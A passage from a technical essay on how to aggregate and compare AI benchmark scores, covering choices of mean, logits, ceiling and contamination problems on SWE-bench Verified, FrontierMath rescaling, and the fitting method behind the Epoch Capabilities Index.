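Finally, the geometric mean can rank models differently depending on whether one counts successes or failures. X and Y tie on the geometric mean of their scores. Their errors are 80 and 20 for X and 60 and 60 for Y, with geometric means of 40 and 60, so X is well ahead on errors. Averaging logits avoids this problem because swapping successes and failures only changes their sign.

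Ranking the models separately on each task and adding up the ranks avoids having to choose a mean. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, tested this in a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks by replacing the scores on some tasks with ones that pointed the wrong way. Two to five bad tasks were enough to ruin the ranking by average score, while their two-stage ranking method withstood at least about twice as many. But ranks discard the size of every gap, so they don't show how far a new model is ahead of an older one.

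### How often the choice changes a ranking

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated four language leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means. The human result rose from 16th place to first on GLUE, a suite of English tasks, and from third to first on SuperGLUE, its harder successor. The order did not change on the multilingual suites XTREME and XGLUE, and they attributed this to the wide gaps between the models there.

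The rise of the human result looks like strong evidence that the mean matters. It isn't, because the columns changed along with the mean. SuperGLUE's official average covers eight tasks, whereas the new averages also include two diagnostic tests, on both of which humans beat the best model, DeBERTa. Calculating both means over both sets of columns separates the two effects:

| SuperGLUE columns | Mean | Humans | DeBERTa |
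|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks | Arithmetic | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Eight tasks | Geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Eight tasks and two diagnostics | Arithmetic | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Eight tasks and two diagnostics | Geometric | 88.7 | 87.6 |

DeBERTa has the higher mean over eight columns and humans have the higher mean over ten, whichever type of mean one uses. GLUE probably has the same problem. On the eight GLUE columns that Shavrina and Malykh print, DeBERTa's geometric mean is 89.7 and the human mean is 85.1, so the human lead must come from columns they left out of the table. XTREME is not a reliable test either, because its printed arithmetic means are lower than the harmonic means for all five models, which is impossible if both summarize the same numbers.

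Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *ATLAS*, a benchmark of how well models handle very long inputs. They combined the same three category scores for 26 models in several ways. Replacing their harmonic mean with an arithmetic or geometric mean barely changed the rankings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995 and no model moving more than three places. Taking each model's weakest category as its score moved one model seven places. The scores themselves changed more than the rankings. For example, a model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (Huang and colleagues give 50.6, an arithmetic error).

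This was a mild test, since most of the averaging had already happened inside the three categories, but two other papers found similar results. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting models on moral questions, tried four averages, including one that halved the weight of a nearly saturated task. No prompting strategy moved more than one place in the ranking. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) compared a plain sum of energy use with a geometric mean and found rank correlations of 0.985 to 0.995. The geometric mean suits energy use better than test scores, because energy use is never zero and has no ceiling. One coding benchmark with long outputs accounted for 27–36% of the variation between set-ups under the plain sum, while no benchmark accounted for more than 20% under the geometric mean.

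Using a harmonic mean instead of an arithmetic mean can change rankings when a model has one score near zero. In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) scored small image-and-text models on seven abilities and combined the scores with a harmonic mean. Gemma-3-4B kept to its correct answers under pressure from a user in only 1.1% of cases, so its harmonic mean was 0.065, while its arithmetic mean was 0.375. Gemma-3n-E4B, which scored 9.3% on the same ability, beats InternVL3.5-1B on the arithmetic mean (0.488 to 0.460) but loses on the harmonic mean (0.308 to 0.361). Whether this heavier penalty is a flaw depends on whether a user could tolerate the weakness.

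### When error reduction helps

Dividing by a small number can exaggerate changes at either end of the range. In *Prompt2Skill*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method for writing instructions that help a model with a particular type of task. They divided each gain by the original score, not by the original errors, and reported an average relative improvement of 36.1%. The same results amount to 10.8 percentage points. They warn that a small baseline score can produce a large relative change. For Qwen3-8B, a rise from 4.4% to 7.9% on spreadsheet tasks accounts for about two thirds of the average relative gain over four benchmarks, but only about 15% of the gain in points.

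Error reduction has the opposite problem. It is safe at the bottom of the range, where a rise from 4.4% to 7.9% removes under 4% of the errors, but fragile at the top. Suppose a reference model scores 98% on one benchmark and 40% on another, with 500 tasks each. A new model that solves 5 more tasks on the first removes half of the errors there, but it would have to solve 150 more on the second to get the same credit. That may be fair if the gain reflects real ability, but luck alone can produce a gain of 5 tasks. The highest achievable score is also unknown, so it is unclear how many of the last 10 errors a better model could avoid.

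The measure therefore works best when the new model beats the reference model on every benchmark and the reference model still makes plenty of genuine errors on each. No benchmark can then contribute more than its equal share of the maximum, and one where the reference model scores 90% can count for as much as one where it scores 40%, which is not possible with raw points. DUMB mostly met the second condition. On sentiment analysis, BERTje's 6.7% error rate meant about 149 wrong answers out of 2,224 reviews, so a few lucky answers could not change the result much. DUMB did not meet the first condition, and this lowered the weak models' averages most. Without sentiment analysis, BERT base's average rises from −42.8% to −22.7%, while DeBERTaV3 large's rises only from 15.7% to 18.4%.

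## Claude Mythos Preview's score near the top of SWE-bench Verified

Error reduction and logits become fragile when a model makes very few errors on a benchmark, as Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Mythos Preview failed about 30 tasks, compared with 96 for Opus 4.6.

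One commentator in an online discussion converted the two scores into time horizons, which turned the 13-point gain into a jump from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commentator had not published the method and distrusted the result because nobody knew the highest score a model could really reach.

### Turning a score into hours

METR's time horizons come from a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. If h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, then for a task that takes a human t hours

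chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Averaging this chance over all the tasks in a benchmark, given their lengths, predicts the model's score. The conversion reverses this calculation to find h from the score. The commentator assumed that β was the average of METR's fitted slopes, since the curves of recent models are about equally steep. The commentator then estimated how long the SWE-bench tasks had taken people from the times at which programmers had saved their changes, corrected for pauses, and assumed that the lengths follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Under these assumptions, each score corresponds to one time horizon.

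Apart from the ceiling, there were good reasons to doubt the conversion. It gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 6 hours, half of the 12 hours that Donahue cites from METR. A jump from 6 to 34.4 hours in the 61 days between the two announcements would mean a doubling every 24 days, whereas METR's recent trend was a doubling every 4.3 months. Another participant pointed out that Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 in general but no better on SWE-bench Verified, so the conversion would have missed that improvement. This participant preferred to compare Mythos Preview's gain on the harder SWE-bench Pro with earlier gains between Claude models, and guessed at an 80% time horizon of 2.5 to 4 hours, compared with 11 hours from the conversion.

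The tasks are also very short for measuring a horizon of 34 hours. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the benchmark's annotators expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour, and only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. METR found these estimates too optimistic, though it timed engineers on only six tasks. At the steepness implied by the commentator's figures (β of about 1.2), a model with a 6-hour horizon would complete about 95% of half-hour tasks and 90% of one-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Either the tasks take much longer than the annotators thought, or many of its failures had little to do with task length.

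METR's tests don't settle the matter because, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview from February or March, not the version that scored 93.9%.

### The unknown ceiling

If faulty tasks put the ceiling at c, the odds of success for a score s become s / (c − s).

If the highest attainable score is 100%, the odds are 93.9/6.1 = 15.4 for Mythos Preview and 80.8/19.2 = 4.21 for Opus 4.6. The logits are 2.73 and 1.44, a gap of 1.30. If the ceiling is 95%, the odds are 93.9/1.1 = 85.4 and 80.8/14.2 = 5.69, the logits are 4.45 and 1.74, and the gap is 2.71. Lowering the ceiling by five points roughly doubles the measured improvement.

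| Assumed ceiling | Gap in points, rescaled | Error reduction | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.1 | 68% | 1.30 |
| 98% | 13.4 | 76% | 1.58 |
| 97% | 13.5 | 81% | 1.80 |
| 95.5% | 13.7 | 89% | 2.37 |
| 95% | 13.8 | 92% | 2.71 |
| 94% | 13.9 | 99% | 5.03 |

Nearly all of the change comes from Mythos Preview. A ceiling of 95% reduces its distance from the top from 6.1 points to 1.1, while Opus 4.6 is still 14.2 points below the ceiling. The raw-point gap between the two models barely changes.

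The conversion to hours has the same problem. The commentator's four published horizons are enough to reconstruct the method roughly. With a ceiling of 95%, a modest allowance for broken tasks, the reconstruction gives Opus 4.6 about 9 hours and Mythos Preview more than 200. The second number is not credible, but apart from that allowance it follows from the same assumptions as the 34.4 hours.

### How many tasks are faulty?

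In June 2025, Brand and Denain tried to count the faulty tasks. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. If the same rate held across all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Also applying that rate to the tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raised the figure to 10%. They settled on 5% to 10%, which suggests a ceiling on scores between 90% and 95%.

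OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task, for example, is to make a program read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mention. A correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions had not requested.

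If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. That ceiling looked plausible in February, when the best score was 80.9%. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Even if all its failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed 51 of them.

Models can pass some faulty tasks, so counting the faults does not give the ceiling. A model can guess the hidden name from the project's naming conventions, which is arguably a skill, or it may have seen the original fix in its training data, which isn't. In June Anthropic reported 95.5% for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, so a ceiling of 95% is too low for that model at least. If every model has the same ceiling, it is at least 95.5%, and the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is at most 2.37 logits. But if a model's ceiling depends on how many of the original fixes it has seen, the two models may have different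 ceilings, in which case no single correction works for both.

Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed its tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes. Maintainers can reject working code, for instance because it is badly written, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was wrong, but the study does show that passing the tests doesn't guarantee a usable repair.

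OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, though Anthropic still reports Verified. OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation, after an AI-assisted review flagged 27.4% of Pro's tasks as broken and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labeled "Flawed", although it still gives the older estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, because 16 do not run reliably on its systems. It expects this to make almost no difference, but in the worst case it could move a score by 3.2 points, about half the gap between Mythos Preview's score and 100%.

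### Memorised answers

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, which AI developers use as training data. Half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, so Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination high.

OpenAI tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified tasks by having GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions do not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it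 recalling that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

Memorisation could explain how a model scores above a ceiling set by faulty tests. To check Mythos Preview for it, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised, discounting any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flagged comments copied word for word. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models had been flagged and recalculated the scores, repeating this for the full range of probability thresholds on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. At its reference threshold, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, leaving a lead of at least 9.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

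The check looks for solutions that resemble the original, so it may miss a model that has memorised one hidden parameter name and writes the rest itself. Anthropic also noticed that as it put the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level, which is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones. But the flagged tasks were harder for the older models, so removing them would narrow the lead even without any memorisation. The 3.5 points could therefore overstate or understate the effect of memorisation. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and noted similar gains on internal tests that appear in no training data. It seems right that Mythos Preview has a large lead, but the exact size is less certain, because with so few failures left, a handful of memorised fixes changes it substantially.

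### Sampling noise near 100%

Five hundred tasks are a sample of all the repairs that someone might have put in the benchmark, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. For a score p on n tasks, the standard errors are approximately

in points: √(p(1 − p) / n)

in logits: 1 / √(n p(1 − p))

The quantity p(1 − p) gets smaller towards 100%. It sits on top of the fraction in one formula and at the bottom in the other, so the noise moves in opposite directions:

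| Model | Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 1.1 | 0.19 |

Solving one more task raises the score by 0.2 percentage points anywhere on the scale. In logits, the increase is 0.013 at Opus 4.6's score and 0.035 at Mythos Preview's.

If the two samples were independent, the gap of 1.30 logits would have a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.7. That interval is too wide, because both models attempted the same tasks and some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Anthropic also averaged Mythos Preview's score over five runs, which reduces run-to-run variation but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

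A lower ceiling makes the logit noisier. With a ceiling of 95%, Mythos Preview would have failed only five or six of 475 solvable tasks. The standard error of its logit rises to 0.43, and one more solved task adds 0.2 to the logit. The ceiling is still the larger problem, because noise leaves the gap uncertain by about 0.4 either way, while ceilings between 95.5% and 100% move it by more than one logit.

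### FrontierMath, where Epoch AI could count the errors

Epoch AI had firmer evidence about the ceiling of FrontierMath's first version. It found error rates of 43% in the main part, Tiers 1–3, and 40% in Tier 4, which has the hardest problems, and it rescales scores on both parts accordingly.

The correction is large even for scores that look far from saturation. Suppose one model scores 40% on the old Tiers 1–3 and its successor scores 50%. Taken at face value, the gain is 0.41 logits. After rescaling, the scores are 70% and 88%, which puts the successor close to the top of the benchmark, and the gain is 1.11 logits, nearly three times as much.

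Rescaling is safer on this mathematics benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified. When a problem's answer key is wrong, a model is unlikely to pass by luck, because it would have to make the same mistake. Most of the problems are also unpublished, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to a subset. Epoch AI reviewed the whole set, while the audits of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that models had trouble with.

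In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42% by 12 June, when Epoch AI released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed. A raw score of 50% would have become 75% (1.10 logits) under the May figure and 88% (1.97 logits) under the final one for Tiers 1–3.

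Repairing the problems and testing the models again is better than rescaling. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the new score. But scores on the new version were soon near the maximum. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026.

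### What a score near the top still shows

Ihle and Bynke treat a benchmark as a sensor, which explains why these difficulties occur together. The uncertainty in a model's capability is the noise in its score divided by the slope of the benchmark's curve of score against capability at that point. The curve flattens near the top, so the same noise produces more uncertainty there.

Ihle and Bynke quantify this for FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the ECI, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4, about five times as uncertain. They assume the noise in the score is the same everywhere, though they acknowledge it is smaller near 0% and 100%. If sampling were the only source of noise, the uncertainty would grow by a factor of about 2.3 instead of five. Neither factor accounts for uncertainty about the benchmark's ceiling.

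Mythos Preview's 93.9% is on the flat part of the curve, but it still shows that the model was better than Opus 4.6 at this kind of repair. The lead is about six standard errors, most of it remains after the memorisation check, and a faulty task that neither model can solve lowers both scores equally. The score sets a lower limit on Mythos Preview's ability but no upper limit, since a much stronger model could not have scored much higher. It therefore does little to show where the model stands on a general index, which Anthropic estimated from a wider set of benchmarks.

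When two models both score near the top, even their order is doubtful. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, a difference of eight tasks. That is 0.32 logits, with a standard error of 0.29 if the samples are treated as independent.

The size of an improvement has to be estimated from a benchmark on which both models score well below the top. In Anthropic's June results, Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95% and 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a newer set of software tasks written by the projects' own maintainers, they scored 29.3% and 13.4%. If 100% is attainable on both benchmarks, the gaps are 0.89 logits on SWE-bench Verified and 0.99 on FrontierCode. If both ceilings are 95.5% instead, the SWE-bench gap triples to 2.69, while the FrontierCode gap rises only to 1.00. A logit on one benchmark still need not represent as much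 capability as a logit on the other, because each benchmark has its own slope.

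## The Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates difficulty and slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the main statistical alternative to a plain average, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI adapted the method from item response theory, which educational testing researchers developed to compare students who took different exams.

### The formula

The index assigns one number to each model, its capability, and two to each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. Together they give the score that the model should get on the benchmark:

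expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because σ is the inverse of the logit, the formula also has a simpler form:

logit(expected score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

The slope is therefore the number of logits a model gains on the benchmark for each extra point of capability. Ho and colleagues relate it to how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of the others, so scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. Scores climb more slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

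Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. The first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

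A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. In a plain average of raw scores, ARC-AGI would therefore contribute more than twice as much as WeirdML to the average's increase. A rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to 5.1 index points on WeirdML but only 1.9 on ARC-AGI. At the frontier's pace of 14 index points a year, that is about four months of progress on WeirdML and less than two on ARC-AGI.

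Steep benchmarks also saturate sooner. On ARC-AGI, expected scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points, which frontier models would gain in 11 months. On WeirdML, the same rise takes about 35 points, which they would gain in two and a half years.

### Fitting all the numbers at once

Epoch AI has to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores, since none of them are known in advance. When it launched the index, Epoch AI explained that it counts models as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. These definitions depend on each other, so they have to be solved together, like simultaneous equations. Given the capabilities, anyone could plot a benchmark's scores against them and read off its difficulty and slope, and given the difficulties and slopes, anyone could work out a model's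 capability from its scores. The fitting program searches for values that satisfy both conditions as closely as possible.

If one model has scores only on old benchmarks and another only on recent ones, averaging can't compare them because they share no benchmarks. The index can compare them, but it needs models from the years between that have scores on both groups, because those scores show how the two groups relate. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues had to estimate 255 numbers, one for each model and two for each benchmark, from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per number.

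The fit uses only benchmark scores, without release dates, developers or computing power, so the steady rise of the frontier over time is a result of the fit and not an assumption.

The choice of zero and unit comes last. Epoch AI first fits the numbers on a provisional scale and then converts each capability C to an index value:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

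A person uses the same proportion when placing a new model by hand with a reference model and an older one. The index instead computes every position from all the scores at once, including those of models that share no benchmark with the anchors.

### How the index relates to an average

Suppose the new model and the reference model have scores on the same benchmarks. Call the slope of each benchmark α, its logit gain g, and the capability gap between the two models Δ. Subtracting the reference model's formula from the new model's gives, for each benchmark,

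g = α × Δ

The difficulty cancels. Each benchmark therefore gives its own estimate of the gap, g/α, and if scores contained no noise, all the estimates would agree. With noise they disagree, and the usual way to combine them is weighted least squares. It picks the Δ that minimises the sum of w(g − αΔ)², where the weight w is larger for benchmarks with less noise in the logit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

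Δ = Σ(w × α × g) / Σ(w × α²)

If all benchmarks have the same slope and the same noise in logits, α and w come out of the sums and the result is

Δ = (average logit gain) / α

So averaging logits is a special case of the index's method. The older model in the hand calculation supplies the slope. In the invented example from the start, the reference model's average gain of 0.733 logits over 10 scale points is a slope of 0.0733 logits per point.

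When the slopes differ, averaging logits still gives the right value apart from noise, because the average logit gain equals the average slope times Δ. But it uses the evidence less efficiently than the general formula, which is a weighted average of the separate estimates g/α, with a weight of w × α² for each benchmark. With equal noise in logits, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML, because its slope is 2.6 times as steep. Steeper benchmarks get more weight because the same amount of noise in logits produces a smaller error in capability.

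### Weighting by information

The noise in logits is not equal, however. Epoch AI assumes that a score p varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of

2s × √(p(1 − p))

where s is the standard deviation at a score of 50%, which the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. A small change in p changes the logit by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. The standard deviation of the logit is therefore about 2s/√(p(1 − p)), and since the best weight is one divided by the square of that,

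w = p(1 − p) / 4s²

This treats the reference model's position as known, so only the new model's score adds noise. The weight is highest at a score of 50% and falls towards 0% and 100%. With the same slope and the same s, a benchmark score of 90% counts 36% as much as a score of 50%. A score of 97% counts about a ninth as much, and a score of 99% about a twenty-fifth.

Epoch AI says that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. The formula implies that this is true for strong models, which have saturated the easy benchmarks. The easy benchmarks are more informative about weak models, which score near zero on the hard ones.

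Error reduction and plain logits, in contrast, weight gains near the top more heavily. The table below shows how much a gain of one percentage point counts at different scores, compared with the same gain at 50%.

| Method | 50% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error reduction | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Logits | 1 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Logits weighted by information | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row may look surprising. Taking the logit multiplies a small gain by 1/(p(1 − p)), and the weight then multiplies it by p(1 − p), so the two cancel. For small gains and equal noise, the formula becomes

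Δ ≈ Σ(α × percentage-point gain) / Σ(α² × p(1 − p))

The numerator sums the raw percentage-point gains, giving steep benchmarks more weight. The denominator is how much that sum should rise for each point of capability. If every shared benchmark is nearly saturated, the denominator is small, so a small total gain implies a large but uncertain improvement. If some benchmarks are in the middle of their range, they determine most of the result. Averaging raw points goes wrong near the top of the range because it converts points to capability at a rate taken from an older pair of models, which were on a steeper part of the curve.

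The equivalence is approximate. It breaks down for scores very close to 0% or 100%, where the noise distribution Epoch AI uses is lopsided, and for large gains, over which the weight changes.

The invented example shows the effect. The four slopes below are rougher than those in the index because they come from the reference model's gains over the older model rather than from many models.

| Benchmark | New model's score | Gap implied by this benchmark | Weight in a plain average of logits | Weight by information |
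|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 9.2 | 28% | 12% |
| B | 75% | 7.7 | 21% | 27% |
| C | 55% | 10.7 | 26% | 55% |
| D | 97% | 4.1 | 25% | 6% |
| **Estimated position** | | | 158.0 | 159.3 |

Benchmark D, which is almost saturated, loses most of its influence. Two more solved tasks there raised the plain logit estimate by 1.4 points but raise the information-weighted one by only 0.3. The whole estimate is also less noisy. If s is 10 percentage points on every benchmark, the standard error of the new model's position falls from 5.5 points with plain logits to 3.9 with information weights.

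An error of 3.9 points still corresponds to more than three months of progress. Benchmark C now has over half of the weight, so if the new model is unusually good at what C tests, information weighting makes the estimate worse. The method handles chance errors in scores much better than it handles a lopsided choice of benchmarks.

### The founding paper's checks

Ho and colleagues used a simpler fit than the present index. They minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values, which took a few seconds on a computer. This fit treats a five-point miss as equally bad at 50% and at 97%, although scores near the top vary less. The weight in the formula above is then proportional to the square of p(1 − p), so a score of 97% counts about a 74th as much as one of 50%. The present index gives scores near the top more influence than the earlier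 fit did, but still much less than a plain average of logits does.

Epoch AI first checked that the rankings matched users' experience of the models. For instance, GPT-5 ranked above o3. Next, it compared predicted and actual scores. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The statistical model was fitted to mostly the same scores, so good agreement shows that a single number per AI model summarises the data well, but it is weaker evidence that the index would predict new results.

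A stronger test used METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit. Ho and colleagues randomly chose about 60% of the models that METR had measured, fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability, and tested the line on the other 40%, where the R² was 0.85. They also tried to predict time horizons from each benchmark on its own. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared too few models with METR's data, and the median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means that guessing the average would have worked better.

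Six single benchmarks had a higher R² than the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 0.97. But none of the six had more than 13 models, about half as many as the combined scale, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few. The combined scale's result is also less precise than it looks, since 40% of roughly 26 models is only about ten. Time horizons and capabilities have both risen steadily over time, so some correlation between them was bound to appear. This trend helps the single benchmarks too, so comparing the combined scale with them is more informative than the figure of 0.85 alone.

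The fitted line gives a way to turn capability into hours:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5, at 2.65 on the paper's scale, the formula gives a time horizon of about 3 hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. For GPT-4, at 1.60, it gives just under 4 minutes, while METR measured 5.4. In the formula, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the ECI. Epoch AI estimated roughly 5 points per doubling when it launched the index. At 14 points a year, a doubling every 5 points takes 4.3 months, which matches METR's recent trend.

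Repeating this test on the current index would be less clean because the two measures are no longer independent. Epoch AI did not use METR's results as an input at launch, but METR Time Horizons is now one of the index's 59 benchmarks. One benchmark out of 59 can't account for much of a correlation.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data where capability began to grow twice as fast, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the cases that had none. In the real data, growth sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2. Given the number of false alarms, this was suggestive evidence at best. Epoch AI has since found a larger difference. Models trained to reason at length before answering have improved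 by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the earlier kind. Epoch AI sorted the models into these two groups in advance, so it did not have to search for the date of the break.

### Where the method goes wrong

Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Almost all models score badly on a new, hard benchmark, so the fit has to estimate the middle of the curve from scores on its flat bottom alone.

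Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and models at 150 and 155 solve 2 and 4 of them. The two logits are −3.89 and −3.18, which gives a slope of 0.143 and a difficulty of 177. If the stronger model had solved 6 tasks instead, the slope would be 0.228 and the difficulty 167. Those two extra tasks lower the difficulty by ten points, or about nine months of progress. When a model first does well on such a benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty will usually fall, and the positions of other models will change with it. The model itself will not usually jump to an absurd position, because the fit also has to match its other scores.

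In the founding paper, Ho and colleagues also admit that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight, though the questions have not changed. Item response theory normally uses the result on every question, but they had only the average score for many benchmarks, so the fit treats each benchmark as one piece of evidence, whatever its size.

In the invented example, splitting benchmark C into two halves with the same scores and noise would raise its share of the weight from 55% to 71% and move the new model from 159.3 to 159.8. The standard error would also shrink by a fifth, even though the split adds no information. The current index includes similar cases, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and two parts of FrontierMath. Two versions of a benchmark do provide more information than one, but a model that is unusually good at the skill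 they test will tend to do well on both. The fit treats the errors on them as independent, so its uncertainty estimates are probably too narrow when a model has such a specialty.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the set of benchmarks was also likely biased towards mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that users who disagree with the selection could apply the method to their own set or give some benchmarks more weight, as long as enough models have scores on them.

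### The present version

The current index uses Bayesian fitting instead of finding a single best fit. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown and weights them by how well they fit the data. Epoch AI reports the weighted average as a model's ECI, with a 90% credible interval, the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability if the assumptions are right.

The Bayesian version also estimates the noise of each benchmark, whereas the founding paper treated all errors alike. A benchmark whose results agree poorly with the others gets a large s and therefore a small weight. This protects the index from unreliable tests, but it also reduces the influence of a test that measures something real that the others don't. For a benchmark with few scores, the Bayesian version bases the slope partly on the typical slope of the others. This should make difficulty estimates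 for new benchmarks more stable, because two solved tasks can no longer change the slope as much.

The initial assumption for s is centred on 10 percentage points. Randomly selecting 500 tasks would cause a standard deviation of only about 2 points at a score of 50%. The larger value leaves room for models' uneven strengths, which the index has to treat as noise because it describes each model by one number.

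The two anchor models are fixed at 130 and 150, so they have no interval, and the uncertainty appears in the intervals of the other models. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, close to the upper anchor, with an interval of 148.6 to 150.8. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-4 scores 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1). The interval for StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B, a small 2023 model, runs from 33 to 72.

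By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's list, it runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly old tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. To counter selective reporting by developers, Epoch AI uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. It leaves out models from before 2023 because it has too few scores for them.

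Once a model has the required four scores between 10% and 90%, all its scores count. An earlier rule accepted four scores of any size. The stricter rule is better because four scores of 97%, which would have satisfied the old one, together have less than half the information weight of a single score of 50% on a similar benchmark.

When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, such as different amounts of thinking, Epoch AI uses the highest. This is meant to capture the model's full ability, but it favours models that people have tested in many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. At launch, Epoch AI set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150, but under this rule 150 now represents GPT-5's best results across settings.

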